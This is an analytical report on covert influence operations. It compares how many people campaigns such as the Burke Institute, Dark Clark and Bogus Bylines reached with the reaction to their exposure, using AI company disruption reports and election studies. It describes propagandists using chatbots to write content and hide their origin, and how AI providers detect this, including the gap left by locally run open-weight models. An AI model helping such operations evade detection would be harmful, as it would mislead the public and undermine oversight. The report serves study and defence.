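# Exposed influence operations: how their reach compares with the effects of exposing them

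## What is an influence operation, and what does it mean to expose one?

An influence operation is a coordinated effort to sway opinion or decisions in which the people behind it hide who they are. Governments run such operations and companies sell them. A recent case is the International Burke Institute, a supposed think tank with an address in Tel Aviv. On 25 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) that it had banned a cluster of ChatGPT accounts, very likely run from Russia, whose users had been promoting the institute. The institute's website listed real scholars who had never agreed to appear there. Its social media posts had drawn few views, but within two days of the announcement, news outlets in France, Israel and the United States had covered the story.

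Harm could have come from the posts themselves or from the news about them, and much writing on the subject runs the two together.

### The Burke Institute

Somebody registered the institute's web address in February 2025. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*, checked a web archive and found nothing published at that address before October of that year. OpenAI's investigators sampled 36 articles linked to the institute's listed experts and found that the operators had copied 34 of them from elsewhere online. One of the copied articles, on migration governance, came from the Migration Policy Institute but carried the name and photograph of an Australian professor of food science.

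The institute's own product was a "sovereignty index" of nearly 200 countries. It ranked the United States first and Russia fourth, according to Šlerka (2026) in *International Burke Institute*. One of the listed experts, a vice rector of Masaryk University in Brno, knew nothing of his supposed role until Šlerka's newsroom contacted him. Brandt, in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, found at least three current or former experts from her own employer, the Council on Foreign Relations, on the list, and none of them had heard of the institute. Two other listed experts had died before the institute existed.

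The operators used ChatGPT to write posts and replies that advertised the site, but OpenAI stated that its models had not generated the articles. The Insider's *Kremlin-linked Israeli “think tank” turns into a boxer-shorts parody* (2026) nonetheless credits OpenAI with finding that ChatGPT had produced the institute's published material. This small error makes the operation sound more automated than it was.

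The institute responded the day after OpenAI's announcement. Its statement, which The Jerusalem Post quoted, "strongly rejects the claims" in an article by the French newspaper *Le Monde*. It also argued that citations by third parties do not prove cooperation or common purpose. That is true, but it does not explain the copied articles. Brandt noted that the statement was unsigned and did not address UNICEF's denial of any partnership. Meanwhile, someone quietly changed the byline on the migration article from the food scientist to one of its real authors.

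The site kept publishing into September. In late October, within hours of another investigation by The Insider, unidentified people replaced its rankings with a spoof catalogue of boxer shorts. The model in the pictures had the face of Ilya Gambashidze, head of the Social Design Agency, a Moscow public relations firm that journalists had by then connected to the institute.

### State, commercial and mixed operations

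Facebook's owner, Meta, calls these campaigns "coordinated inauthentic behavior", which Tech Policy Press says is what much of the field means by influence operations. Meta's term is slightly narrower, though. A Meta official, in a transcript on openparliament.ca, defined it as a coordinated effort to manipulate public debate in which fake accounts are central. The broader definition requires only that the people behind a campaign conceal their role, so it also covers a front organisation staffed by real people.

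Neither definition requires false content. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes a Russian network that promoted genuine Reuters and Politico articles about a Kremlin envoy because they suited its purpose. The definitions also don't require a foreign sponsor. Peterson's *Russia focused on US, Ukraine, Africa with coordinated tactics* (2022) reports that Meta had removed more than 200 networks by December 2022, and that two-thirds of them had targeted audiences in their own country. Using generative AI doesn't set an operation apart either, since Meta found some use of it in every network it described in August 2026.

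It is more useful to classify operations by who runs them and for whom. In a state operation, officials or a state body do the work. A network that backed one party in Armenia's June 2026 election comes close to this type. Meta attributed it to ANO Dialog, an organisation that Moscow's city government founded in 2019. In a commercial operation, a firm sells covert influence to clients. Meta judged that one Israel-based network was probably working for several unrelated clients. Its targets ranged from French municipal candidates to the governments of Iran and Angola.

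Many cases are mixed, with a private contractor working for a government. VSquare reported that leaked files connect the Social Design Agency, a private firm, to Russia's Presidential Administration. Forbidden Stories, a consortium of journalists, traced another campaign to one of the two heads of an Israeli influence company, who was presumably acting for the government of Burkina Faso. Who runs an operation affects what exposure can do, because a contractor has customers and bank accounts to lose and an intelligence service mostly does not.

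The requirement that the sponsor be hidden is the hardest part of the definition to apply in borderline cases. The Hanover Institute for Public Policy published more than 100 unsigned articles in under a month, apparently so that AI chatbots would absorb them and give answers more favourable to Israel, according to 404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results*. An American advertising firm runs the institute with Israeli government money. Common Dreams reported that a small disclaimer at the foot of the institute's webpage names the Israeli Government Advertising Agency, so anyone who scrolls down can see the sponsor. But a person who meets the same claims in a chatbot's answer may never see the disclaimer, and for that person the institute works much as a covert operation would.

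### Who exposes operations, and what they can see

From here on, "exposure" means the public uncovering of an operation. Research papers on propaganda usually use the word for a person's contact with a post, as in "exposure to Russian tweets". This report calls that contact "viewing", even where the original papers use "exposure". Otherwise, a sentence such as "exposure had no effect on attitudes" could refer either to propaganda that failed to change people's attitudes or to a news report about an operation that failed to do so.

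Attribution is a further step, in which someone names who is behind the operation and says how confident they are. The Burke case shows how separate exposure and attribution can be, because different people knew different parts of it.

OpenAI could read what the operators typed. They wrote in Russian, asked ChatGPT to remove linguistic clues to their origin, and requested Russian-language summaries of certain Telegram channels' activity. Brandt argues that AI companies should report on such activity regularly, since they can see it in ways that platforms and governments may not. But OpenAI could not establish how the operators were related to a handful of people in Israel who appeared to represent the institute.

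Meta started with information from OpenAI. A platform can see accounts, followers, technical traces and payments, but only on its own services. Meta removed 24 accounts and pages and found about $6,400 of advertising, paid for mostly in dollars, euros and Guatemalan quetzales. It traced the network to "actors in Russia" but did not attribute it more specifically.

The name of a contractor, the Social Design Agency, came from internal files that an anonymous hacker published in May 2025. According to ipress.ua's *Фальшивий аналітичний центр в Ізраїлі пов'язали з російською пропагандою*, a Ukrainian translation of an investigation by VSquare and its partners, the plans set aside about $80,000 for the project's first six months, plus some three million roubles a month for content, opinion leaders and accommodation. Such leaks can be very detailed. *Recent Social Design Agency leak points to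 Storm-1516 coordination*, by gnidaproject, describes one that held proposals for operations against several countries, screenshots of the firm's technical systems and a staff chat directory. But these files come from a contractor that has to impress its client, so a plan or a boast in them is weak evidence that anything worked.

Journalists could phone people, which none of the companies did. VSquare's *Journalist Admits to Receiving Cash to Promote Fake Russian Think Tank* (2026) reports that real experts and media outlets had promoted the institute's content. One of them admitted to taking cash for it and later tried to withdraw the admission. The investigation also linked the institute's founders to a man Estonian authorities suspect of spying for Russia.

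Governments can use criminal investigations and intelligence services, and can impose penalties based on what they find. The US Department of Justice, for example, attributed the early infrastructure of Doppelganger, a long-running Russian campaign that imitates news websites, to three named Russian organisations. Outside researchers rely mostly on public material. *Write like a 38-year-old Israeli woman* (Lyndell and Aronov, 2026) recounts how the security company Cybereason found forged copies of the Israeli news site Walla in 2023. Researchers can learn a good deal about technique from a forged page, but very little about who asked for it.

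### Reach, engagement, persuasion and consequence

Four quantities tend to get mixed up once an operation is in the news.

Reach is the number of different people who saw the material. Investigators rarely know it, so they use substitutes such as follower and view counts. About 200 accounts followed the Burke network's Facebook pages and about 200 followed its Instagram accounts, but $6,400 of advertising could have shown posts to many people who followed none of them. On Telegram, the operation's channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each, but some of those followers may have been fake and many may have followed several channels. View counts can overstate reach because one person can account for several views.

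Engagement means visible reactions (likes, shares and comments), which operators can manufacture. The Israel-based network that Meta removed used AI to mass-produce plausible comments under its own main accounts, to make those accounts look popular and get them shown to more people.

A persuasion effect is the average change in opinion that the material causes, usually in percentage points. Counts of views or likes cannot measure it. According to Wanless (2020) in *On Disinformation*, assessing an effect requires a baseline, a reason to connect a particular action to a particular change, and a way of tracking that change in an audience. She also observes that figures from operators and social media companies, the two usual sources, can exaggerate how well a campaign worked. Operators have an interest in claiming success, and the companies often publish reach or engagement numbers, which do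 not directly measure any effect on the audience.

Political consequences, such as a vote, a law, a resignation or a cancelled contract, are further removed still. Operators sometimes set themselves very easy targets for achieving them. Lyndell and Aronov found that the Social Design Agency had set its Israel team the target that, after two months' work, mainstream Israeli media would start discussing postwar settlements for Ukraine and alternatives to President Zelensky. Journalists covering a major war were likely to discuss both anyway, so the team could have met its target by doing nothing.

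### The Breakout Scale

Reach is hard to count and persuasion is even harder to measure, so investigators often look at how far the material spread instead. They usually use the Breakout Scale, from a 2020 paper for the Brookings Institution by Ben Nimmo, an investigator of influence operations who later joined OpenAI. Its six categories depend on whether material stays on one platform or moves across several, and on whether it stays in one community or spreads to others. The examples in the right-hand column are invented.

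| Category | Criterion | What it would mean for a ranking like the Burke index |
|---|---|---|
| One | One platform, one community | Followers of a single pro-Russian Telegram channel pass it among themselves |
| Two | Several platforms but one community, or one platform but several communities | The same sort of follower shares it on Telegram, X and Facebook; or unrelated groups on X take it up |
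| Three | Several platforms and several communities | Unrelated groups share it on X, Facebook and Substack |
| Four | Mainstream media amplify it | A newspaper cites the ranking as genuine research |
| Five | Celebrities, political candidates or other prominent people amplify it | A party leader quotes it in a speech |
| Six | It triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or contains a call for violence | A ministry changes its policy because of it |

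OpenAI put the Burke operation at the lower end of Category Three because it used several platforms and showed some signs of uptake by authentic audiences. That rating now looks too low. Šlerka reported in October that the index and several of the institute's studies had reached reputable media outlets and academic texts, which is close to the definition of Category Four. Yet a higher category would not imply a large audience, because the scale ranks the routes that material takes and does not measure how many people it reaches. One paid-for article in a respectable outlet can place an operation above another whose posts a million people saw on a single platform.

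The categories cover the spread of an operation's own material, so on the most natural reading, an article debunking the operation, such as *Le Monde*'s, which called the institute a fake, does not count towards Category Four. For the same reason, sanctions that a government imposes on the operators after an exposure should not count towards Category Six, even though they are a policy response. A rater who counted either one would give the operation a higher score for getting caught.

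### Two paths from an operation to its effects

An influence operation can matter by persuading the people who view its material. For that to happen, the operators have to get posts past a platform's defences and in front of real people. Enough of those people have to change their minds to make a difference, and the change has to last until they vote or decide something. The number of people persuaded depends on reach multiplied by persuasive effect, so it is zero if either is zero. If 20,000 people view the material and it raises the share holding the favoured view on a yes-or-no question by one percentage point, about 200 more of them end up holding that view than otherwise would have. With 200 viewers, the figure is two.

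The other path begins when somebody uncovers the operation. Press, public and governments then react, and the size of the reaction need not depend on how many people saw the original posts. Backlash here means the part of the reaction that hurts the sponsor, client or cause, through sanctions, lost business or embarrassment. The reaction can also affect other people. Susan Ariel Aaronson, a George Washington University professor whom the Burke Institute had listed as an expert, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the affair was "causing substantial distrust". Wanless worries more broadly that waves of alarm lead to uninformed responses.

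The exposure alone is not necessarily to blame for such harm. The operators put Aaronson's name on the site, and she was able to object because of the exposure. Exposure can also cut the first path short, as when Meta took down accounts based on information from OpenAI, or lengthen it, as when coverage carries an obscure claim to a larger audience. Some operators may even hope for publicity so that they seem more powerful than they are.

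An influence operation that nobody uncovers can still persuade people, but it cannot set off a reaction to its exposure. Comparisons based on exposed operations therefore leave out every case in which persuasion was the only way the operation could have an effect. There is no good reason to assume that undetected operations were as weak as the exposed ones.

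## How many people do exposed operations reach?

Most of the influence operations exposed in 2025 and 2026 seem to have drawn small audiences, although hardly anyone has counted those audiences properly. Much of the recent evidence comes from AI companies' case studies of customers they have banned. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine influence operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) covers four more. On 8 October, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described two that did much better, a Russian operation it called Dark Clark and an Iranian one it called Bogus Bylines. OpenAI placed Dark Clark in Category Five of the Breakout Scale and Bogus Bylines in Category Four, according to Johnson's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists,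 think tanks* (2026).

The table runs from the lowest-rated operations to the highest. It also includes STORM-2035, an Iranian operation that OpenAI (2025) described.

| Operation | Who ran it | What AI did | Output | Audience | Category | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenyan tweets | An unidentified operator, apparently Kenyan | Wrote tweets in batches of 50 | Posts praising a minister and attacking the opposition | No sign of real users | One | Anthropic |
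| STORM-2035 | Iranian operators | Wrote tweets, some for accounts posing as Latinos | Tweets about Iran's talks with the US | Typically 150–350 views each, with no likes, shares or comments | One | OpenAI |
| LKM Company | A French advertising agency, clients unknown | Wrote articles and rewrote real ones | At least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on roughly 70 sites | Little visible engagement with most articles | Two | Anthropic |
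| Malaysian election platform | An Istanbul technology company, client unconfirmed | Helped build software to target voters and run accounts | About 1,000 fake X accounts and a fake news site | No evidence of uptake by real communities | Two | Anthropic |
| Bangladeshi fake news | One operator, with no proven link to the party the stories favoured | Wrote headlines, stories and image prompts | At least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories | Uncounted; matching videos on several channels | Three | Anthropic |
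| Campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood | UAE government officials | Wrote briefings, reports and UN testimony | About 300 fake influencer accounts and a cloned human rights group | Unconfirmed | Three | Anthropic |
| Fish Food | People linked to Rybar, a Russian network on Telegram and X | Wrote and translated posts | Posts for Rybar and for seemingly unconnected accounts | From 57 to over 150,000 views for tweets in one batch | Three (top end) | OpenAI |
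| Trolling Stone | A scattered, partly hired group defending an alleged cult leader | Wrote articles and comments | Six Facebook pages posing as Argentine news outlets | A few hundred followers for a typical page; some articles on regional news sites | Four (low end) | OpenAI |
| No Bell | A user probably in Russia | Wrote long articles and posts | Articles under a fake academic's name, 53 of them found online | About 3,000 followers for one Facebook page; articles on African news sites | Four (low end) | OpenAI |
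| Radio Lengo Songo | A Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic | Wrote scripts, posts and staff contracts | Daily radio broadcasts | Listeners uncounted | Four | Anthropic |
| Bogus Bylines | Iranian operators, possibly for hire | Helped with articles by fake journalists | Almost 100 articles in roughly a dozen outlets | Readers uncounted; few reactions on social media | Four | Johnson |
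| Dark Clark | Russian operators | Wrote internal reports and helped create fakes | A front think tank, forged audio and planted stories | Uncounted; fact-checks and official denials | Five | Johnson |

The figures in the audience column count followers, views and visible reactions, which were the only data the companies had, so they don't measure reach in the strict sense. The companies had no figures for the operations with the best access to an audience, such as the radio station.

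An operation that posts a lot may still reach few people. LKM Company gave each of its news sites a matching X account and used more than 250 other accounts to comment, yet Anthropic found no evidence that the material had spread beyond the network. The people behind another operation, High Five, wanted to flood the comment sections of Facebook posts. Most of the comments that OpenAI found online got no replies, likes or shares, and the rest got only single-digit numbers of them.

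Anthropic attributes LKM's small audience partly to having disrupted the network "early", which seems to give itself too much credit. The operators registered their sites in mid-2025, and Anthropic's cases date from December 2025 at the earliest, so the network had at least several months and nearly 9,000 articles to attract readers.

View counts can be misleading because operators can inflate them. The Malaysian platform had a setting for how many artificial views each target should receive, and Anthropic saw a request for one million on the prime minister's account. The operators' dashboard recorded views and likes in the millions for one senior official, but such figures should not be read as the number of people reached.

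The low ratings are also somewhat uncertain. Anthropic concluded that the Kenyan tweets had not reached or influenced any real people, but it acknowledges that it can't see what happens to an operation's material after publication. Its evidence supports only the narrower claim that it found no such people. The difference between Categories Two and Three is also unclear. Anthropic put the Bangladeshi operation in Category Three because matching videos had appeared on several channels, but it reported no evidence that they had reached anyone beyond those channels' audiences.

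Some operations don't need a large audience. The campaign by UAE officials included testimony written for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council, with instructions that neither speech mention the UAE. Anthropic's summary of trends describes such testimony as delivered in a live session, but its account of the case says the company could not confirm whether the testimony reached its intended audience. The relevant audience was a room of diplomats, so view counts would not show what happened there.

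### 49 networks in one election

Appel, Kim and colleagues could count the people who saw deceptive posts because they worked with Meta, which supplied data from its own records. Their study, *How deceptive online networks reached millions in the US 2020 elections*, appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026.

The researchers examined 49 networks that Meta had removed for misleading users about who was behind them. All 49 targeted the United States between 26 June 2020 and 15 February 2021, and Meta discovered some of them only after the election. Thirteen fell under Meta's category of coordinated inauthentic behavior. The other 36 were run for money and posted about politics at least partly to attract clicks, so they were not influence operations in the strict sense. The researchers counted the adult US users who had seen each network's posts, either directly or through reshares by accounts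 outside the network.

The networks reached at least 37 million people on Facebook, about 15% of the adults who used it in the United States, and 3 million on Instagram. Three networks accounted for over 70% of the people reached. Rally Forge, an American marketing firm acting for the nonprofit Turning Point USA, ran the largest. Its staff used fake profiles to impersonate Americans of many backgrounds, and 13.4 million people saw the network's posts. A group in Kosovo reached about 10.5 million with a compromised comedy page and six fake accounts, which posted memes and links to sites that copied Fox News. The third network, also apparently run for profit, reached nearly 9.7 million.

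Most of the other networks were much smaller. The median network reached roughly 36,000 users, based on the study's figures for each network. Two networks linked to Russia's Internet Research Agency, the company notorious for its posts around the 2016 US election, reached about 15,500 and 1,800. A network connected to Russian intelligence reached about 30,000, and one connected to the Russian military reached about 2,000. Rally Forge reached more than 270 times as many people as those four networks combined.

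The thirteen networks that were not after money reached 15.3 million American Facebook users with covert political material during that election. Rally Forge, an American firm, reached almost nine in ten of them.

Rally Forge reached most of its audience through resharing. Its own accounts reached 1.3 million people directly, while 13 million saw its posts because someone else had reshared them (some people saw them both ways). The Kosovo group also depended on resharing, although its own accounts reached more people, 3.6 million. Only 5.67% of the Facebook users who saw material from any of the networks reshared it, but that was enough to multiply the audience.

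Most of those resharers were probably genuine, but the study counted any account that Meta had not tied to a network as outside it, so some may have been undetected fakes. Some experimental evidence also suggests that resharing matters. In related experiments, researchers removed reshares from the Facebook feeds of randomly chosen users, who then saw less of the deceptive material. Those users also became less active on Facebook generally, and too few participants had seen any of the material for the researchers to separate the effect of removing reshares from the effect of lower activity.

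### How 37 million people can amount to 0.3%

Appel and colleagues also measured how much of people's political content came from the networks, using data from consenting participants for the 41 days before the election. Among participants who saw anything from a network, this material made up an average of 0.3% of the political content they viewed on Facebook.

The 37 million includes everyone who saw at least one post in the eight months, however many they saw. Facebook users viewed the networks' posts 175 million times, excluding advertisements. That is an average of fewer than five views for each person reached, or about one every seven weeks.

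Most viewers saw fewer posts than that average suggests. The most heavily exposed 1% of active users, about 2.5 million people, accounted for 55% of the views, or roughly 38 each. The other 34 million viewers saw an average of just over two posts each during the whole period. Politics made up less than a tenth of what people saw on Facebook at the time, so 0.3% of their political content was fewer than three in every 10,000 posts they saw.

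A small minority saw more than a trace of the material. At the 99th percentile of participants who had seen any, it made up 3% of political content. On Instagram, 1% of active users accounted for over 96% of views, and a single network run from Mexico and Venezuela reached nearly all the viewers. The people reached on Facebook tended to be older and more conservative than other users. They also spent more time on the site and saw more content from untrustworthy sources in general.

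The most famous estimate in this field is that the Internet Research Agency had a potential audience of 126 million people on Facebook around the 2016 election. That figure covers two years and includes people who may have scrolled past a single post.

Appel and colleagues looked for signs that the material had affected people. Survey participants who had seen posts from two of the profit-seeking networks were worse at telling true information from false. This link largely disappeared once the researchers adjusted for the participants' prior characteristics, but they warn that they cannot tell from their data whether the posts had an effect.

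The study's measurements show, for one set of networks, how widely reach can vary and how much it depends on whether other people share the material. They don't cover generative AI, because the networks operated before ChatGPT existed.

### Dark Clark and Bogus Bylines

Dark Clark took its name from Mia Clark, the invented head of a supposed think tank called the Social Research Center. The center presented itself as a platform for research on Latin America's Indian diaspora and the region's relations with India (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). Russian operators used the Clark persona to hire and pay people in Latin America and direct their research. OpenAI's evidence suggests that these employees worked in good faith and did not know who employed them.

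Lautman (2026), in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin's Network*, reports that the center produced more than 60 articles, many of them original research. They were much more convincing than the Burke Institute's copied articles, but they don't seem to have been what made Dark Clark stand out. Most of the evidence of wide spread comes from cruder work.

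In Ecuador, the operators circulated forged recordings of the Ukrainian consul insulting Ecuadorians. A TikTok video also claimed that Ecuador's government was using shell companies to recruit its citizens to fight for Ukraine. Fact-checkers at Lupa Media reported in March that the claim was false. In Bolivia, during the anti-government protests in May, the operators released a recording of a supposed state water company employee warning that the government was about to declare a state of emergency and cut off water to La Paz. The Bolivian government denied this, according to Johnson.

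In a more elaborate operation in Peru, the operators posed as education officials in Lima and emailed schools with instructions to hold events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whom Russian propaganda has long used to portray Ukraine as a Nazi state. The operators told their superiors that some schools complied and sent back photographs. Articles accusing Ukraine of spreading extremism in Latin America then appeared in Peruvian and Polish media. OpenAI confirmed that the articles existed, and a Polish member of the European Parliament responded to one of them.

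The evidence for these episodes is uneven. OpenAI could check published articles and official denials, but the only evidence that the schools took part is the operators' own account. Lautman notes that in some of their reports the operators exaggerated their successes or took credit for events they had no part in.

Bogus Bylines was a simpler operation. Its Iranian operators invented at least seven journalists, pitched editors articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran, and got almost 100 of them published or syndicated between July 2025 and October 2026. Antoniuk reports that the outlets were mostly small or medium-sized publications on international affairs, although one had nearly 2 million Facebook followers. Those followers could have come across the outlet's articles, but the count doesn't measure how many people read the ones by invented journalists. The operation's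 comments on social media attracted few likes, views or replies.

Johnson describes these two as the first high-impact campaigns that OpenAI had reported, but the two operations in February, Trolling Stone and No Bell, had already reached the low end of Category Four by placing articles on news sites. Dark Clark appears to be the first operation that OpenAI has put in Category Five.

That rating is harder to interpret than it looks, because Johnson treats fact-checks and official denials as signs of success. A denial shows that officials knew of a claim and took it seriously, but it is weak evidence of how many other people had heard it. Johnson reasons that authorities deny a story when it has become too big to ignore, and sometimes they do. But a government facing protests might well deny a rumour about cutting off a city's water after hearing it from a few dozen people, because the rumour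 would be dangerous if it spread.

This makes the scale partly circular for comparing an operation's reach with the reaction to it. If an official denial raises an operation's rating, high ratings will go with strong reactions because the reactions helped to produce the ratings. The Polish politician's response raises the same difficulty. Category Five is meant for amplification by prominent people, such as a politician who repeats a planted story. A politician who rebuts the story is reacting to it, though the rebuttal may also bring it to new readers.

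Dark Clark still clearly did better than an operation like STORM-2035, whose tweets nobody shared. Real editors published Dark Clark's stories, and officials in more than one country heard of its forgeries. But a Category Five rating does not show that it reached millions, and nobody has published a figure for how many people it reached.

### What carried the successful operations

The operations that reached many people mostly did so through someone else's existing audience. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), OpenAI checked the successes that the Dark Clark and Bogus Bylines operators had reported and found that efforts to place false stories in established media appeared to reach more people than efforts that relied on fake social media accounts.

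No Bell shows that the deception can be simple. Many of its articles appeared under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, who supposedly had a doctorate from the University of Bergen. OpenAI found no trace of him in Norway's national research database or the university's library. The photograph published with some of his articles matched one on a St Petersburg law student's profile on a Russian networking site. An editor could have discovered this in minutes, but several evidently didn't check, so the articles reached readers who would never have visited the operation's own Facebook pages, most of which had almost no followers.

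Broadcasters can extend an operation's reach even further. The Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, set up and funded Radio Lengo Songo in 2017, according to an investigation by All Eyes on Wagner that Anthropic cites. Years later, when the station had long had listeners, a Russian speaker in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic, was using Anthropic's chatbot Claude to turn talking points against France into scripts that sounded like the work of local journalists. Claude made the scripts quicker to write. Anthropic linked the user to Politology, an influence organisation that grew out of Wagner. The operators also got material onto the national broadcaster by offering places on a Russian training programme for foreign journalists in exchange for airtime.

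Anthropic found the widest authentic reach in cases like this, where state media distributed the content. Some of these cases are hard to classify as covert, since anyone watching the Russian channel RT can find out who funds it. But staff hid the origin of Russian claims by passing them through several outlets, so that readers would take them for independently confirmed reports. Even in these cases, the traceable audiences were not always large. One Telegram post that matched Claude's text exactly had about 2,000 views.

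Fish Food allows a rough comparison of how far different accounts spread text from the same source. One of its users asked ChatGPT for seven tweets in a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on X, each posted by a different account. The most popular had over 150,000 views and came from an account with more than 600,000 followers. The least popular had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers. OpenAI concluded that the number of followers mattered more than the use of AI. Six tweets are a small sample, and the accounts surely differed in other ways, but the most popular tweet got over 2,600 times as many views as the least popular, which makes that conclusion hard to dispute.

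Ben Nimmo, who devised the Breakout Scale, had made the same argument on OpenAI's behalf two years earlier. He told NPR, in a story carried by Michigan Public (2024), that AI helped operators write more and translate better but did not solve their main problem of getting the material in front of people credibly. The cases since then mostly support him, though AI can help with distribution indirectly. The Bogus Bylines operators used ChatGPT to prepare their pitches to editors, and the Dark Clark operators used it to help run an organisation that employed real people.

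### Are the exposed operations just the clumsy ones?

The evidence above covers only operations that somebody caught. One objection is that competent operators avoid detection, so investigators study the failures and conclude that influence operations fail.

An operation can be bad at secrecy without being bad at reaching people. LKM's sites gave themselves away in September 2025 by publishing almost identical articles within three minutes of one another. Iranian propagandists used VPNs to hide their location from Anthropic, then typed the names of their institutions into Claude. The people behind Dark Clark discussed staff wages and whom to fire in reports they produced with ChatGPT, yet theirs is the highest-rated operation that OpenAI has described. AI companies detect operations mainly from what users type, which has little to do with whether anyone later reads the result.

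Operations that reach large audiences may be more likely to be exposed, because they give journalists, fact-checkers and platforms more reason to investigate. The sample of exposed operations could therefore be missing many small failures as well as some successes, and it isn't obvious which group is larger.

One piece of evidence favors the objector's view. Meta publicly discloses its removals of coordinated inauthentic behavior but often does not announce its removals of other deceptive networks. In the 2020 data, the 36 less publicised networks reached 27.7 million Facebook users, compared with 15.3 million for the 13 publicised ones. Two of the three largest networks were among the less publicised. Anyone relying on Meta's announcements that year would probably have missed most of the people who saw deceptive posts. These networks were run more for money than to win votes, so they are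 an imperfect stand-in for undetected influence operations, but they show that the publicly known cases can be smaller than the rest.

Because reach is so unequal across networks, missing cases are less of a problem for the claim that a typical operation is small than for claims about the combined audience of all operations. If investigators missed another 49 networks in 2020 and most of them resembled the median one, the total number of people reached would hardly change, whereas missing a single network as big as Rally Forge could raise the total by as much as a third. For this reason, Appel and colleagues present their figure of 37 million as a minimum.

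A very large undetected operation's posts would still be public, and people would argue about them. Its sponsor would remain hidden, and people would take the material for ordinary viral content, as those who reshared Rally Forge's material did.

Early intervention also makes reach harder to judge, because it can stop an operation before anyone knows how far it would have gone. If an AI company bans an account during the planning stage, it will record a small audience however dangerous the plan was. This is only a minor problem for operations such as LKM's that had months to run, but a greater one for a surveillance vendor's stock of over 255 fake accounts, which Anthropic found before it saw any sign of their use.

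### What each investigator misses

Meta could count how many people saw a Rally Forge post on Facebook, but not how many saw the same message in an email or on another site. Appel and colleagues note that Meta had not preserved some data on certain networks, and they had to accept Meta's judgement about which accounts belonged to which network.

AI companies see much more of an operation's planning but much less of its results. To find out what happened, their investigators search the internet for text that matches what the model wrote. If an operator rewrites a paragraph before posting it, or reads it out on a livestream, they may not find it. So when investigators report no engagement, they may have missed the posts.

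Each company also sees only the use of its own models. The No Bell user, for example, asked ChatGPT to write image prompts for Google's Gemini. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an operation Anthropic exposed that involved the same people as one OpenAI had disrupted the year before. The companies connected the operations because both had published their findings.

When operators run an open-weight model on their own computers, no AI company can see what they do with it. OpenAI saw part of one such effort in October 2025, when a user associated with Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who soon afterwards became Japan's prime minister. The model refused. Later that month the same user asked it to polish a status report on the campaign, which had evidently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. Other reports by this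 user described hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and locally run Chinese models, including DeepSeek and Qwen.

OpenAI's investigators then searched for the campaign and found memes and hashtags that matched. The most-watched video they found on one YouTube channel had four views, and the most-viewed meme on the art site Pixiv had 108. According to the user, platforms had removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts within days. This is only one case, and OpenAI probably found only part of it. Investigators know about it only because one person wanted help with the paperwork. Still, it helps test the objection about clumsy operators, because it involved a large state organisation using models that no Western company could monitor, and the visible part still reached few people.

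The companies also have an interest in what they find. OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (May 2024) carried the subheading "no significant audience increase due to our services". A company that sells a writing tool would like people to believe that propagandists gain little from it. It may also want credit for catching them, which would be a reason to exaggerate their reach. In some cases the company is itself a target. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* described covert posts against data centres. The high ratings in October 2026 suggest that OpenAI will report an embarrassing result when it finds one, but the company chose which cases to publish and rated them itself, on a scale its own investigator devised.

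Outsiders cannot easily check how many people an operation reached. In August 2024, Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that let researchers and journalists follow public posts on Facebook and Instagram. In 2025, the US government closed the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force and the State Department office that tracked foreign information manipulation. Independent researchers can still find fake websites and count visible likes, but they cannot see who viewed a post or what an operator typed into a chatbot. Appel and colleagues got viewing data through an unusual arrangement with Meta, but their results appeared more than five years after the election they studied.

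## Does the material change the minds of people who see it?

The best field studies have found no sign that Russia's Twitter campaign around the 2016 US election changed the opinions or votes of the people who saw it. But in experiments, a single propaganda article or a short argument with a chatbot can change opinions substantially. Both findings can be true because experimenters supply an attentive audience that a real operation would have to find for itself.

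### Russian tweets in 2016

Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, tracked 1,496 American Twitter users through the 2016 campaign. The polling company YouGov surveyed them in April and late October, then asked after the election whether and how they had voted. The researchers also collected eight months of posts, 1.2 billion in all, from every account these people followed, and used Twitter's own data to identify those from Russian influence accounts. They could therefore see what had appeared in each person's feed, but not what the person had read.

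Few people had much Russian material in their feeds. About 15 people, or 1% of respondents, accounted for 70% of the viewings. In the last month of the campaign, respondents received an average of about four Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news organisations and 35 from politicians. The median respondent received no Russian posts. The posts also went mostly to people who needed no persuading. Strong Republicans received roughly nine times as many as Democrats or independents.

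Eady and colleagues checked whether people with more Russian posts in their feeds changed their views more between the surveys. They asked about eight issues, including a border wall and tariffs on China, and about how far apart the two candidates seemed. They found no meaningful link between the posts and voting or any of these views.

The data could rule out large effects but not small ones. For 17 of 18 measures of opinion, the researchers could exclude a relationship bigger than 0.2 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary). That limit is about 20 times the effect of televised issue advertisements in field experiments they cite, which moved opinion by about 0.01 standard deviations.

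The researchers put a tighter limit on the effect on votes. Their best estimate is that the Russian posts reduced support for Donald Trump by 0.18 percentage points among the people surveyed, with a 90% interval from a loss of 1.15 points to a gain of 0.78. They compare the top of this range with Trump's winning margin in Wisconsin, 0.77 points, and state that the effect was below 0.7 points in 95% of their simulations. The 0.7-point figure doesn't quite match their published interval, which extends just past the Wisconsin margin.

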